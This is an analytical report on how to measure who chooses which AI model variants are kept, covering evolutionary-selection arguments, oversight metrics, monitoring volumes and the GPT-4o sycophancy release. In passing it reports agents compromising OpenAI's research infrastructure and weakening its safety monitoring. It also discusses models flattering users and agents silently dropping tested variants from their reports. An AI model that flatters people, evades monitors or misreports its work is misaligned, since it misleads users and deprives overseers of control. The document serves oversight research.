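Comparing teams within one company would rule out some of these causes, because the teams share the same investors and pay the same prices for chips. Suppose junior hiring falls from ten to four in the teams that use agents most and from ten to nine in the teams that use them least. A funding cut that affected every team equally couldn't explain the difference. But the company might have moved junior posts from one kind of research to another, so it would also need to check whether the teams that use agents most were doing as much research as before.

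## Ways to measure who chooses which model variants are kept

Company accounts and staff numbers can be evidence that AI has taken over some research work, but they contain almost no information about decisions on which model variants to keep. A model variant is any candidate the company could keep or drop, such as a change to training, a saved copy of a half-trained model, a finished model awaiting release or an agent design.

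### From first idea to retirement

A company makes five main kinds of selection decision between having an idea and switching a model off.

| Decision | What competes | What usually informs the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Which ideas to try | Proposed changes, such as kinds of sparse attention | Judgement, past results, the cost of a test |
| Which small experiments to scale up | Changes that did well in small models | Scores, and a guess about whether the gain will last in a larger model |
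| Which saved training state goes forward | Copies of the model from different points in training | Test scores, signs of unstable training |
| Which candidate to release | Finished models | Ability, safety tests, running cost, competitors' plans |
| Which model to retire | Models already in use | Popularity, running cost, the quality of the replacement |

The third decision is which saved copy of a model to keep. Training software saves copies at intervals so that engineers can go back if something goes wrong, and the latest copy isn't always the best. Companies share the fifth decision, which released models to keep, with their customers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how developers and users discard and replace models according to how well they perform after release.

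Early decisions limit later ones, because a company can't release a variant it has already dropped. There are also far more of them. A company might test thousands of changes in a year, scale up dozens and release a handful of models. AI is likely to take over the early decisions first, since there are too many for people to consider one by one and most mistakes do little harm. A company's statement that people approve every release covers only the fourth row of the table.

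AI's share of the labour is a poor measure of who makes any of these choices. A dairy farmer can leave nearly all the work, including feeding and milking, to machines and still decide what the herd will be like by choosing the bull that will father next year's calves. Another farmer might feed every cow by hand but always use whichever bull a computer program ranks first.

### The argument about selection

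Some of the concern about who makes these choices comes from writers who apply evolutionary theory to AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development meets the only three conditions natural selection requires: models vary; new models resemble old ones, because they reuse their code, data and methods; and some models spread more than others, because companies copy whatever succeeds.

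Hendrycks states the point generally with the Price equation, which describes how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. If successors closely resemble the variants they came from, the equation reduces to

change in average trait = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*.

Here *z* measures the trait in a variant, *w* is the variant's chance of surviving, and Cov is the covariance of the two, which is positive when variants with more of the trait survive more often. Suppose half of a company's variants flatter their users (*z* = 1) and half don't (*z* = 0). Test users slightly prefer flattery, so 20% of the flattering variants survive each round, compared with 10% of the others. Dividing the covariance (0.025) by the average of *w* (0.15) gives a rise of about 17 percentage points, so the share of variants that flatter goes from 50% to 67%. After two more rounds it is 89%. This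 happens without anyone at the company choosing flattery, even if a person approved every variant that survived.

Hendrycks expects competition to favour more dangerous traits in the same way, including deception and the pursuit of power. A model that is tightly built into a company's daily operations is also harder to retire, so it tends to last longer. In a fictional scenario in the same paper, people check an AI system's output carefully at first. After months or years without needing to correct it, they remove the checks to save effort.

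Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that breeding meets the same three conditions and can produce very different animals. Breeders have made many kinds of dog obedient and gentle by refusing to breed from aggressive ones. An animal is usually considered domesticated if humans control its reproduction, so house cats are only partly domesticated, as most choose their own mates. For AI, Boudry and Friederich take reproduction to mean the choice of which systems companies develop, select, approve and release, and they consider it fully under human control so far. Boudry's Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) likewise says everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. On this view, a person who sets the selection criterion still controls the result, even if software applies it to thousands of variants.

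Boudry and Friederich point out that being domesticated doesn't make something safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

Hendrycks had already considered the comparison with breeding and found it of little use, because people nominally in control often have to choose whatever keeps them competitive. If a company must release its most capable variant or lose its customers, it makes little difference who approves the release. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can lead to results nobody intended, but they don't regard it as blind selection. The disagreement is largely about how much freedom the person choosing has, which can't be measured by counting human approvals. Better evidence of freedom would be decisions that put the company at a disadvantage, such as dropping the variant with the best benchmark scores because it was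 less honest than the runner-up.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and human control erodes. They consider ecosystem scenarios more dangerous but don't think breeder scenarios are safe. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why breeding AI may not be like breeding livestock. Farmers selected animals for traits that didn't affect people's ability to control them, whereas AI companies select for cognitive ability, which may make their models harder to control. A company could therefore lose control of its models even if people still made every choice about which variants to keep.

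In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that evaluators of complex AI systems can judge only outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that evaluators can judge only outward behaviour, but notes that breeders had the same limit for thousands of years, before anyone understood genetics. However, a breeder's mistake usually affects a few litters, while a released model that fails once in 10,000 uses and is used a million times a day would fail about 100 times daily.

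The distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to apply without measurable thresholds, as Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They propose assessing the selection pressures an AI system faces and whether it can copy itself, preserve changes to its own prompts or code, generate new variations, and act on the outside world. These tests could show that a system is starting to evolve without people, but finding out how much people inside a company still choose which variants are kept requires evidence about particular decisions.

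### Asking the people who decided

Chan and colleagues propose collecting evidence through a short survey for each high-stakes decision, such as launching a training run, dividing compute among teams or deploying a model. A company could attach the survey to the approval forms that people already fill in.

Respondents would tick every statement that applied: AI generated the options, supplied analysis, drafted the documents, made a recommendation that people adopted with little change, or raised a concern that altered the decision. They would then rate how crucial the AI system was and describe how people oversaw it.

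The separate statements are more useful than the overall rating because a rating of "very crucial" could describe several kinds of involvement. If AI drew up the options, the person could choose only among things the AI had thought of. If it analysed options that people had drawn up, people had more influence over the result. If it raised a concern that changed somebody's mind, it may have improved a decision that a person still made.

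The survey's main weakness is that it relies on subjective judgements from people who may prefer to understate AI's role. A manager who approves a training run is unlikely to write that an AI system had effectively chosen it. Even honest answers may be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed, and AI's influence on a decision is probably harder to notice. A person who chooses among 20 variants may also not know that software had already discarded 980 others. Companies could reduce this problem by using logs to automatically answer the factual questions, such as who or what generated the options.

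Chan and colleagues list the survey among the most feasible ways for companies to start tracking oversight, yet rate its feasibility only low to moderate. A company can easily collect answers, but it first has to define which decisions are high-stakes. If it includes only training runs that cost over $1 million, the survey will miss the small experiments in which most variants are discarded. The answers would also reveal much about the company's strategy, so they would be hard to publish.

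### Formal and real approval

Chan and colleagues also propose that companies list which actions AI systems may take and what human approval each requires. The actions could include changing production code, starting training runs, deploying models and opening sensitive data. For each, companies would report the default rule and any notable exceptions. They rate this as more feasible than the survey, because companies that use agents have to set such permissions anyway.

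A permission list describes policy, which can differ from practice. Chan and colleagues warn that a company might grant exceptions easily, or that people might approve requests without really considering them. The table compares an invented company's rules with what happened there in one month.

| Action by an agent | Formal rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run costing up to $10,000 | No approval needed | 400 runs, of which 50 were parts of one experiment |
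| Start a more expensive run | One researcher approves | 60 requests, all approved, 45 of them after one minute |
| Deploy a new model | A committee approves | One deployment, after two weeks of discussion |

If the 50 related runs cost $9,000 each, an agent spent $450,000 on a single experiment without asking anyone. The agent may have divided the work that way only for convenience. A limit on total spending per experiment would cover this case, but each added rule makes the list longer and harder to compare with another company's.

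The second row shows why it is worth recording how long people spend on each approval. If a request comes with a ten-page analysis, nobody can read it in one minute, so those 45 approvals were a formality unless the researchers had seen the analysis before. A long approval time is much weaker evidence of careful review, because the request might have sat unopened all afternoon. Averages can also hide quick approvals. If the other 15 approvals took an hour each, the average for all 60 was about 16 minutes. Time per approval means very little for the deployment in the third row, since many people discussed it over two weeks.

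Another gap in permission lists is that they cover what an agent does but not what it leaves out. An agent that tests 300 variants and reports the best three has discarded the other 297. It needed permission to run the tests, but probably not to omit most of the results from its report. A company could fix this by treating the removal of a variant from consideration as a separate action, with a rule about who may do it and a log of each case.

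### The variants that nobody sees

A company could use such a log to report the share of variants that automated scoring drops before a person sees them. In the following example, this share leads to a very different conclusion from the sign-off rate.

Suppose automated scoring cuts 1,000 variants to 20, and a person picks one of those. The human sign-off rate is 100%, because a person approved the only variant that went forward, even though people saw only 2% of the variants.

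One way to measure how much of the choice the machine and the person each make is to count bits. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing one of 1,000 equally likely variants takes log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. If the machine keeps one variant in 50, leaving 20, it supplies log₂(50), or about 5.6 bits. The person then picks one of the 20 and supplies log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits, which is 43% of the total. This calculation is an illustration, not a published measure.

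The 43% assumes that the AI system has no influence on which of the 20 the person picks. If it also ranks them and the person always takes its first choice, the human part falls to zero. Between these extremes, suppose the person takes the first choice with probability *q* and otherwise picks evenly among the other 19. The person then supplies

−*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂((1 − *q*) / 19)

bits, and the machine supplies the rest.

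| How often the person takes the AI's first choice | Bits from the person | Human part of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as if there were no ranking | 4.3 | 43% |
| 50% | 3.1 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 9% |
| 100% | 0 | 0% |

Sign-off is 100% in every row. Measuring in bits also has serious faults. It captures how far a choice narrows the options but not the reasons for it, so a person who chose by rolling a 20-sided die would also score 43%, while a careful expert who studied all 20 variants and agreed with the AI every time would score zero.

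The result also depends on the assumption that all the variants start out equally likely to be chosen. If 900 of the 1,000 were broken and nobody would have chosen them, the real choice was among 100. The machine then supplied only log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits, and the human share rises to 65%.

Measuring the gain in quality gives yet another answer. Suppose the variants' quality follows a bell curve and the automated score measures it perfectly. The average variant on the shortlist is then about 2.4 standard deviations better than the average of all 1,000, and the best is about 3.2 better. Automated scoring therefore provides about three quarters of the possible gain before the person starts, and the person can add at most the remaining quarter.

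The share of variants that people see is easier to explain than any of these calculations, but it depends on how many variants the agents generate. If the agents produce 10,000 variants instead of 1,000 and people still look at 20, the share falls from 2% to 0.2%, even if the extra 9,000 are trivial variations that no researcher would have wanted to see. The company also has to decide what counts as seeing a variant, since reading a row in a long table of scores is different from spending an hour testing a model.

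A more informative check would be to have people examine a random sample of the variants the machine dropped. If they would have kept 5 out of 50, the machine probably discarded about 98 of the 980 against their judgement. If they would have kept none of the 50, the true rate is probably below 6%, which could still mean more than 50 variants. This check takes time, but unlike the number of bits or the share seen, it tests whether the automated scoring follows human preferences.

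### Overturned recommendations

Another measure is how often people overturn an AI system's recommendation. A high rate is fairly good evidence that people are deciding for themselves, but a low rate could mean either that the recommendations are good or that nobody is paying attention.

In this invented comparison, two companies each receive 1,000 recommendations, and reviewers never overturn a good one.

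| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Share of bad ones that reviewers catch | 90% | 18% |
| Recommendations overturned | 18 | 18 |
| Bad recommendations approved | 2 | 82 |

Both companies would report an overturn rate of 1.8%. Hendrycks's fictional company removed its checks because of similar evidence, a long period in which nobody had needed to correct the AI. Removing the checks for that reason would be reasonable for Company A but reckless for Company B.

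Planted bad candidates could tell the two apart. A company would secretly add variants with known faults to the ones that reviewers see, each with a recommendation to keep it. With 40 planted candidates, reviewers at Company A should catch about 36 and those at Company B about 7. The result can also be used to estimate how many of the real recommendations are bad:

share of bad recommendations = overturn rate / share of planted candidates caught.

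This gives 2% for Company A (1.8 / 90) and about 10% for Company B (1.8 / 17.5). If reviewers also overturn some good recommendations, the company needs to plant good candidates too and correct for that error.

Chan and colleagues propose a similar test in which agents are instructed to commit sabotage. To prevent damage, the sabotage would have to take place in a copy of the company's research environment, which makes the test less realistic. The result would also reflect the whole monitoring system, including its automated parts, whereas planted candidates test the attention of the people who approve real decisions.

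Making the planted faults realistic would be difficult. Reviewers will spot a variant that produces gibberish, but that doesn't show whether they would notice one that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. The most worrying faults are ones the company doesn't yet know how to imitate. Reviewers who know about the test may also read more carefully, which is good, but the result might not hold after the planting stops. The company would need a reliable way to withdraw any planted candidate that a reviewer approved, before it wasted an expensive training run.

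Small sample sizes are another limitation. If reviewers catch 36 of 40 planted candidates, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 97%. That is precise enough to distinguish the two companies, and a team that reviews hundreds of experiments a month could easily repeat the test. But a company that releases three models a year can't plant 40 bad ones, and an overturn rate based on three decisions is close to meaningless. For releases, a detailed account of how people reached each decision would be more useful.

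### Who wrote the scoring rule

If Boudry and Friederich are right that the person who sets the criterion governs the result, companies should record who wrote the rule that scores variants. Small changes to the rule can decide which variant is kept. Suppose variant A scores 90 for ability and 60 for safety, and variant B scores 80 and 90. With weights of 70% on ability and 30% on safety, B ranks first by 83 to 81. With weights of 80% and 20%, A ranks first by 84 to 82. If an agent proposes the new weights as part of a routine update and a researcher approves them without much thought, the agent has in effect chosen A. Someone could later select A by hand because it ranks first and sincerely report that a person made the decision.

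It is often hard to tell who wrote the criteria for scoring a model. Many companies score a model's answers with a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model learns from examples that people or other AI systems have rated, not from written rules. A company could record who chose the examples, who rated them and who approved the finished reward model, but those may be three different groups, and AI may have helped each of them.

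Rana and Singh recommend that developers of powerful agents keep lineage records, which trace how each version of a system came from earlier ones. The records would cover reward models as well as prompts, memory, tools and model variants. With them, a company could rescore last month's 1,000 variants using the last version of the scoring rule that a person had carefully checked. If 19 of the 20 shortlisted variants stayed on the shortlist, later changes to the rule made little difference. If only five did, the changes had more influence than most of the decisions that people formally approved.

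Even a rule that a person wrote alone can produce results the person didn't want, as with the users' ratings that favoured flattery. Boudry and Friederich cite Darwin's distinction between methodical selection, in which breeders pursue a deliberate goal, and unconscious selection, in which they change a breed unintentionally by favouring certain animals. To tell which kind has occurred, people have to rank some of the variants themselves, without seeing the scores, and compare their ranking with the rule's, because knowing who wrote the rule isn't enough.

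This comparison matters most when selection runs for many rounds without a person, as in automated evolutionary search, where software generates variants and a scoring rule keeps or drops them. If the rule makes the same choice a person would have made 95% of the time, the chance that it matches the person in all of 20 rounds is only about 36%. Some differences will be harmless, but each round builds on the survivors of the last, so a person who looks only at the final variant can't recover the variants discarded in early rounds.

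## What is known about who makes those choices now

AI companies publish far more about who writes their code than about who chooses their models. None seems to report how many variants its software discards before a person sees them, or how often people overturn an AI system's recommendation. Most of the available evidence is about the first and last steps of the process, choosing what to try and what to release.

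### What the companies say

OpenAI makes the broadest claim. It stated in September 2026 that its staff choose the aims of its research and which findings to follow up, and that people "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". It published usage data alongside this statement, but the only relevant figure is the small share of agents' tokens that goes to high-level planning, which is weak evidence for the claim.

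The claim about pausing has better support, because OpenAI did pause. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Some experiments with Astra-class models continued until early August, but most of the chips they used went to testing safety and security improvements.

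A company with close rivals loses ground when it pauses, so OpenAI's pause is fairly good evidence that people there can still stop the process. However, they paused only because of a serious security incident. The pause is weak evidence about who decides, in an ordinary week, which experiments to scale up.

Anthropic describes a similar division of labour in its June report. It says that people supply the goal of engineering work but no longer need to supply the method. In research, it thinks people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, though it doesn't expect this advantage to last indefinitely. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the company tracks its agents partly because they might start to make more consequential decisions, such as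 setting the direction of research.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also discussed limiting their own future choices. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that each company commit to a series of limits and cross each one only once it can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would depend partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the main phase of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and wrote that recursive self-improvement without human oversight must be avoided.

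With such a limit, people would make part of the decision to scale up before they had a promising model and a competitor close behind. But as Kaplan notes, pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A company could stay within a limit based on loss alone and still make its models much more capable later in training.

Less evidence is available about other developers. Google says that engineers approve AI-written code, but this concerns changes to software, not decisions about which models to keep. In their financial disclosures, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai report what they spent on research, but not who decided what to do with the results.

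### Tests of research judgement

Anthropic has some data on how well its models choose. In one study, it looked at real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. It showed various Claude models only the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

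Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The sample was 129 moments, so the true figure for Mythos Preview could plausibly be between 56% and 72%.

The 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a fraction *d* of all moments are detours and the rest are strong, the model would win

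0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

of all comparisons. If researchers take a detour 10% of the time, the model wins 24%. It wins half only if they take a detour at more than two thirds of all moments, which would be a remarkably bad research team. The calculation is crude because many real moments are neither detours nor strong moves, and Anthropic reports nothing about those.

Claude was also the judge, and a model may favour answers that resemble its own. The 20% result rules out a judge that nearly always picks Claude's step, but not one with a milder preference. If the judge wrongly chose Claude's step in a tenth of the cases where the researcher's was better, a true rate of 60% would come out as 64%. The judge also had the outcome of the researcher's step, but had to predict the outcome of Claude's. Carrying out both steps on a random sample of moments would be a much better test, though it would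 cost more.

Anthropic presents the study as an early signal and uses the human choices mainly as a fixed baseline for comparing models. The study is reasonable evidence that newer models choose better next steps than older ones. But diagnosing a crashed run is a much narrower problem than deciding which new training method should get a large share of the company's chips.

An earlier experiment came closer to that decision. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers and tested whether models and human experts could tell which had done better on benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 for the task and let it search for related papers. On ideas about language processing, it was right 64% of the time, compared with 49% for the experts. Neither the experts nor models without the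 special training did better than chance. The experts were therefore a weak baseline, and they were judging other people's ideas without being able to run experiments.

A predictor like this could still be useful at 64% accuracy. A company that used it to choose which idea to test from each pair would run half as many experiments, but it would drop the better idea about a third of the time. It normally wouldn't find out which ideas those were, because it would never test them.

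### Agents that chose their own experiments

In another project, published in April 2026, Anthropic let agents make the choices themselves. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared what they found and tried again. Anthropic measured success as

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

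The floor is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does when it learns from correct answers. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a result of 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the real gap in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using roughly $18,000 of compute.

The agents designed every experiment, so within this project they decided which ideas to try and which to abandon. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, or 100 agent-workdays, while two people working for a week put in about ten workdays. The agents' higher score therefore isn't good evidence of better judgement, because someone who can run far more experiments can choose them less carefully and still score higher.

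The result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases. A person or an AI system would still have had to decide whether to try the method at that scale, and a 97% score would have been a misleading guide.

Anthropic expects critics of this evidence to say that choosing problems is the most important part of research, and that people still do it. It replies that big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. It says Claude does this kind of work well. Anthropic puts setting direction at a single-digit percentage of the work, but gives no data for this.

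If setting direction took 5% of a researcher's time and now takes all of it, that researcher can direct 20 times as much work. This could greatly speed up a company without any improvement in AI's taste, provided that people can direct the extra work equally well. One of Owen's interviewees thought that researchers come to understand a problem partly by writing the code themselves. An Anthropic employee quoted in the same June report described days when everything breaks and added, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

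A researcher at Anthropic told METR that some experiments used to go untried because writing the code for a single idea could take one or two days (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). With help from AI, staff now try far more ideas, so more of the selection happens after the tests, when there are many more results to compare. Anthropic says that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

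### What people have time to check

Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest how little of the agents' work people can look at. One system checks what an agent is about to do and can block it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the September figures, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that the system had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in a month.

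Another system examines work that agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person. At half an hour each, reading those 50 would take 25 hours a week, and reading all 100,000 would take 1,250 people working full time.

Sending one flagged transcript in 2,000 to a person may be enough, because most of the flags may be false alarms and the automated ranking may put the serious cases at the top. People could check this by reading a random sample of the flagged transcripts that never reached them. If they read 300 and found nothing serious, the true rate would probably be below 1%, but that could still mean up to 1,000 serious cases a week. The figures also depend on the monitoring staying intact, and OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its internal agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

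Even perfect monitoring of this kind would reveal little about who selects model variants. Anthropic describes the measure as its ability to oversee and intervene in the actions that agents take on its systems. A monitor for dangerous actions might not flag an agent that omitted from its report most of the variants it had tested.

People also make fewer choices during a task than they used to. In June, Anthropic reported that the rate at which its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude had fallen steadily for a year. On the most open-ended tasks, the share of sessions in which Claude clearly succeeded without correction rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May, again as judged by a Claude model. Each correction is a small human choice about how the research should go. Corrections may have fallen because Claude has improved or because people pay less attention.

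### A release that the test results favoured

The most detailed public account of a release decision is about an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew within days. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

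The choice began well before the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company often tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into one candidate. In this case, the changes included how the model used feedback from users, its memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear.

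A company that tests changes separately can miss small effects that add up. Suppose a model flatters users in 4% of its answers, each of three changes adds 3 percentage points, and testers notice a problem only above 10%. Each change alone raises the rate to 7% and passes. All three together raise it to 13%, a result nobody saw when deciding which changes to keep.

One of OpenAI's changes added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers as an extra reward signal in training. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

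The finished candidate then did well on automated tests of ability and behaviour. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare versions by trying them on real users, the small group who tried the new one seemed to like it. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers' main worry was its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

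Despite a few people's negative impressions, OpenAI chose to release an update with good results because the users in the test had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, staff saw that something was wrong, and they changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

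People made the final decision after hearing objections, so human control was complete as measured by the sign-off rate. But they gave the testers' judgement less weight than users' ratings. OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to train the model, then looked at the same kind of data in its A/B tests. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well on a test of approval, so the test was a poor check for this fault.

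This could happen without a recommendation from any AI system. The GovAI framework's survey, which asks how AI contributed to a decision, might have recorded almost no AI influence on the release. Asking what evidence would have been enough to stop the launch would have revealed more, because testers' doubts were apparently not enough at the time.

OpenAI promised to start treating problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to give more weight to hands-on testing. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many launches it has since delayed because of testers' impressions, which would show whether the policy made a difference.

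This is one case, and the public knows about it because it went wrong. When testers persuade a company to drop a candidate that scored well, outsiders usually never learn it existed, so the published record may understate the influence of human judgement. The case also dates from before agents did much of OpenAI's research, so it is better evidence of how a company can favour test results over people's judgement than of how often this happens now.

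### A retirement that users delayed

A few months later, users had a much more visible influence on which model OpenAI kept. When the company launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained, including some who had become attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

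In April, OpenAI withdrew a version that users liked in tests, because its staff concluded that the users' approval was misleading. In August, it restored a model that its staff had decided to drop. OpenAI made the final decision both times, but the second decision is hard to explain without the protests. Hendrycks's argument that models last longer once people depend on them fits this case fairly well, although the dependence was partly emotional and kept the model available for only about six more months.

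Users can influence only the choices they see. They could demand GPT-4o back because they had used it, but they couldn't protest when OpenAI dropped candidate models before release, because they didn't know about them.

### The decisions in between

Set against the five kinds of selection decision, the public evidence is very uneven.

| Decision | Public evidence on who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which ideas to try | Company statements, tests of judgement, staff interviews and a project in which agents chose every experiment |
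| Which small experiments to scale up | Company statements |
| Which saved training state goes forward | Apparently none |
| Which candidate to release | A detailed account of one update in 2025, and company statements |
| Which model to retire | One reversal after users protested |

The gaps in the second and third rows matter more than you would expect from their number, because companies drop most of their variants before the release stage. A person may well approve every large training run, as OpenAI's statement implies, but no public source shows how many smaller experiments that person considered, who ranked them, or how often the person disagreed with the ranking. The closest thing to evidence is in Brinsa's account, which says Anthropic staff described early signs of more autonomous work in some parts of model training but doesn't identify those parts.

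Anthropic probably has some of the missing evidence. To build its automation index, it sampled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. IT之家 reports that Anthropic sorted these tasks into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Some of those categories presumably cover decisions about what to scale up. Publishing their automation levels would reveal more about who selects Anthropic's models than the overall index does, because such decisions may take too little time to affect the index much.

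## Who reports the figures and how they can be checked

Almost every figure on automation inside an AI company comes from the company itself, whose staff decide what to count, do the counting and choose what to publish. For example, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026, then announced that it had met the goal, based on its own definition and measurements. Gear Live (2026) criticised OpenAI for grading itself but accepted that its usage figures describe something real.

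### Reasons to report high or low

AI companies have reasons to make AI's share of their research look large. They sell the same models to other businesses, so heavy use by their own researchers is good advertising. Toner and colleagues warn that companies may also release data selectively to support a story that attracts investors. Chan and colleagues expect companies with strong benchmark results to publish them for marketing and recruitment, and companies with weak results to withhold some of theirs.

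Companies also have reasons to make the share look small. Chan and colleagues suggest that a company might understate automation because it fears government intervention. Evidence that AI does better without people could also alarm the public about unemployment or losing control of AI.

These incentives affect different measures, so they don't cancel out. A company benefits most from a high figure for the work its agents do and a low figure for their part in important decisions. OpenAI's November report fits this pattern. It reported a sharp rise in agents' success rates, but Udinmwen also quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". Both statements may well be true, but a company would want to give this impression whether or not it was accurate, so the claim about people needs at least as much checking as the claim about agents.

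Admissions that hurt a company deserve more weight. Anthropic had little to gain by saying that its eightfold rise in merged code overstates productivity, and OpenAI had little to gain by publishing a 25% success rate on an important kind of coding.

### What would make two companies' figures comparable

Even honest companies can report very different numbers for the same work. Suppose two companies each complete 600 one-hour tasks and 400 ten-hour tasks in a month. At both, agents complete 360 of the short tasks and 40 of the long ones without help, and another 120 long tasks with corrections from a person. AI's share then depends on whether a company measures work in tasks or hours, and whether it counts the corrected tasks as done by AI.

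| Which tasks count as AI's | Every task counts equally | Tasks count by their hours |
|---|---|---|
| All that agents completed | 52% | 43% |
| Only those they completed without correction | 40% | 17% |

One company could truthfully report that AI does 52% of its research and development, and another could report 17%. Readers could compare the figures only if both companies weighted tasks the same way and used the same rule for attributing a task to AI.

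The companies would also need to sample tasks in the same way. If the second company's records missed half of its long tasks at random, its 17% would become 22%. A larger sample from the same records wouldn't fix this. With a random sample of 15,000 tasks, about the number Anthropic used to build its index, chance would rarely move a share of 26% by more than about one percentage point. But a decision that two people make in conversation may leave no record to sample, and many choices about which model variants to keep could be made this way.

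Finally, the companies would need to use the same list of tasks, which requires agreement on what counts as AI research. Chan and colleagues count safety and security research. Toner and colleagues define AI research as work that improves AI capabilities, including the design and manufacture of better hardware. Under this definition, a company that designs its own chips would have to count its chip engineers' work but could leave out much of its safety team's work.

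Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to agreeing on the task list, since both have drawn on Epoch AI's. They differ most on how they attribute work to AI, since Claude can lead a task without completing it unaided. A third party could measure part of this difference by writing a few hundred realistic task records and having both companies' classifiers rate them. This would show which classifier is stricter without either company revealing any of its research.

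OpenAI has already given up some secrecy to make comparison easier. When Jakub Pachocki published the company's pretraining loss in November, he acknowledged that this showed competitors more clearly where it stood, but thought that shared safety measures were more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for accepting a real disadvantage.

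Companies would need common rules even for reporting pretraining loss, because their models divide text into tokens differently. A model with a loss of 2.0 per token and four characters per token has a loss of 0.50 per character. A model with a loss of 2.2 per token and five characters per token looks worse per token but is better per character, at 0.44. The companies would also have to test their models on the same text.

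### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

The three leading American developers have safety frameworks, documents stating what precautions they will take as their models become more capable. All three frameworks cover automated AI research, and Chan and colleagues describe the thresholds as they stood in March 2026.

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, then current, has a threshold based on compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". METR's October estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled uses a different baseline, a period when progress had already accelerated. If progress in that period was 1.9 times as fast as before, as Epoch AI's index suggests for the best models, another doubling would make it 3.8 times as fast.

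By the same arithmetic, the industry was progressing at almost twice its old pace in 2024, when AI did little of the research. The calculation is rough, because a capability index may not measure progress the way Anthropic intends. But it shows that the threshold is useful only if someone can estimate how much of the acceleration AI caused.

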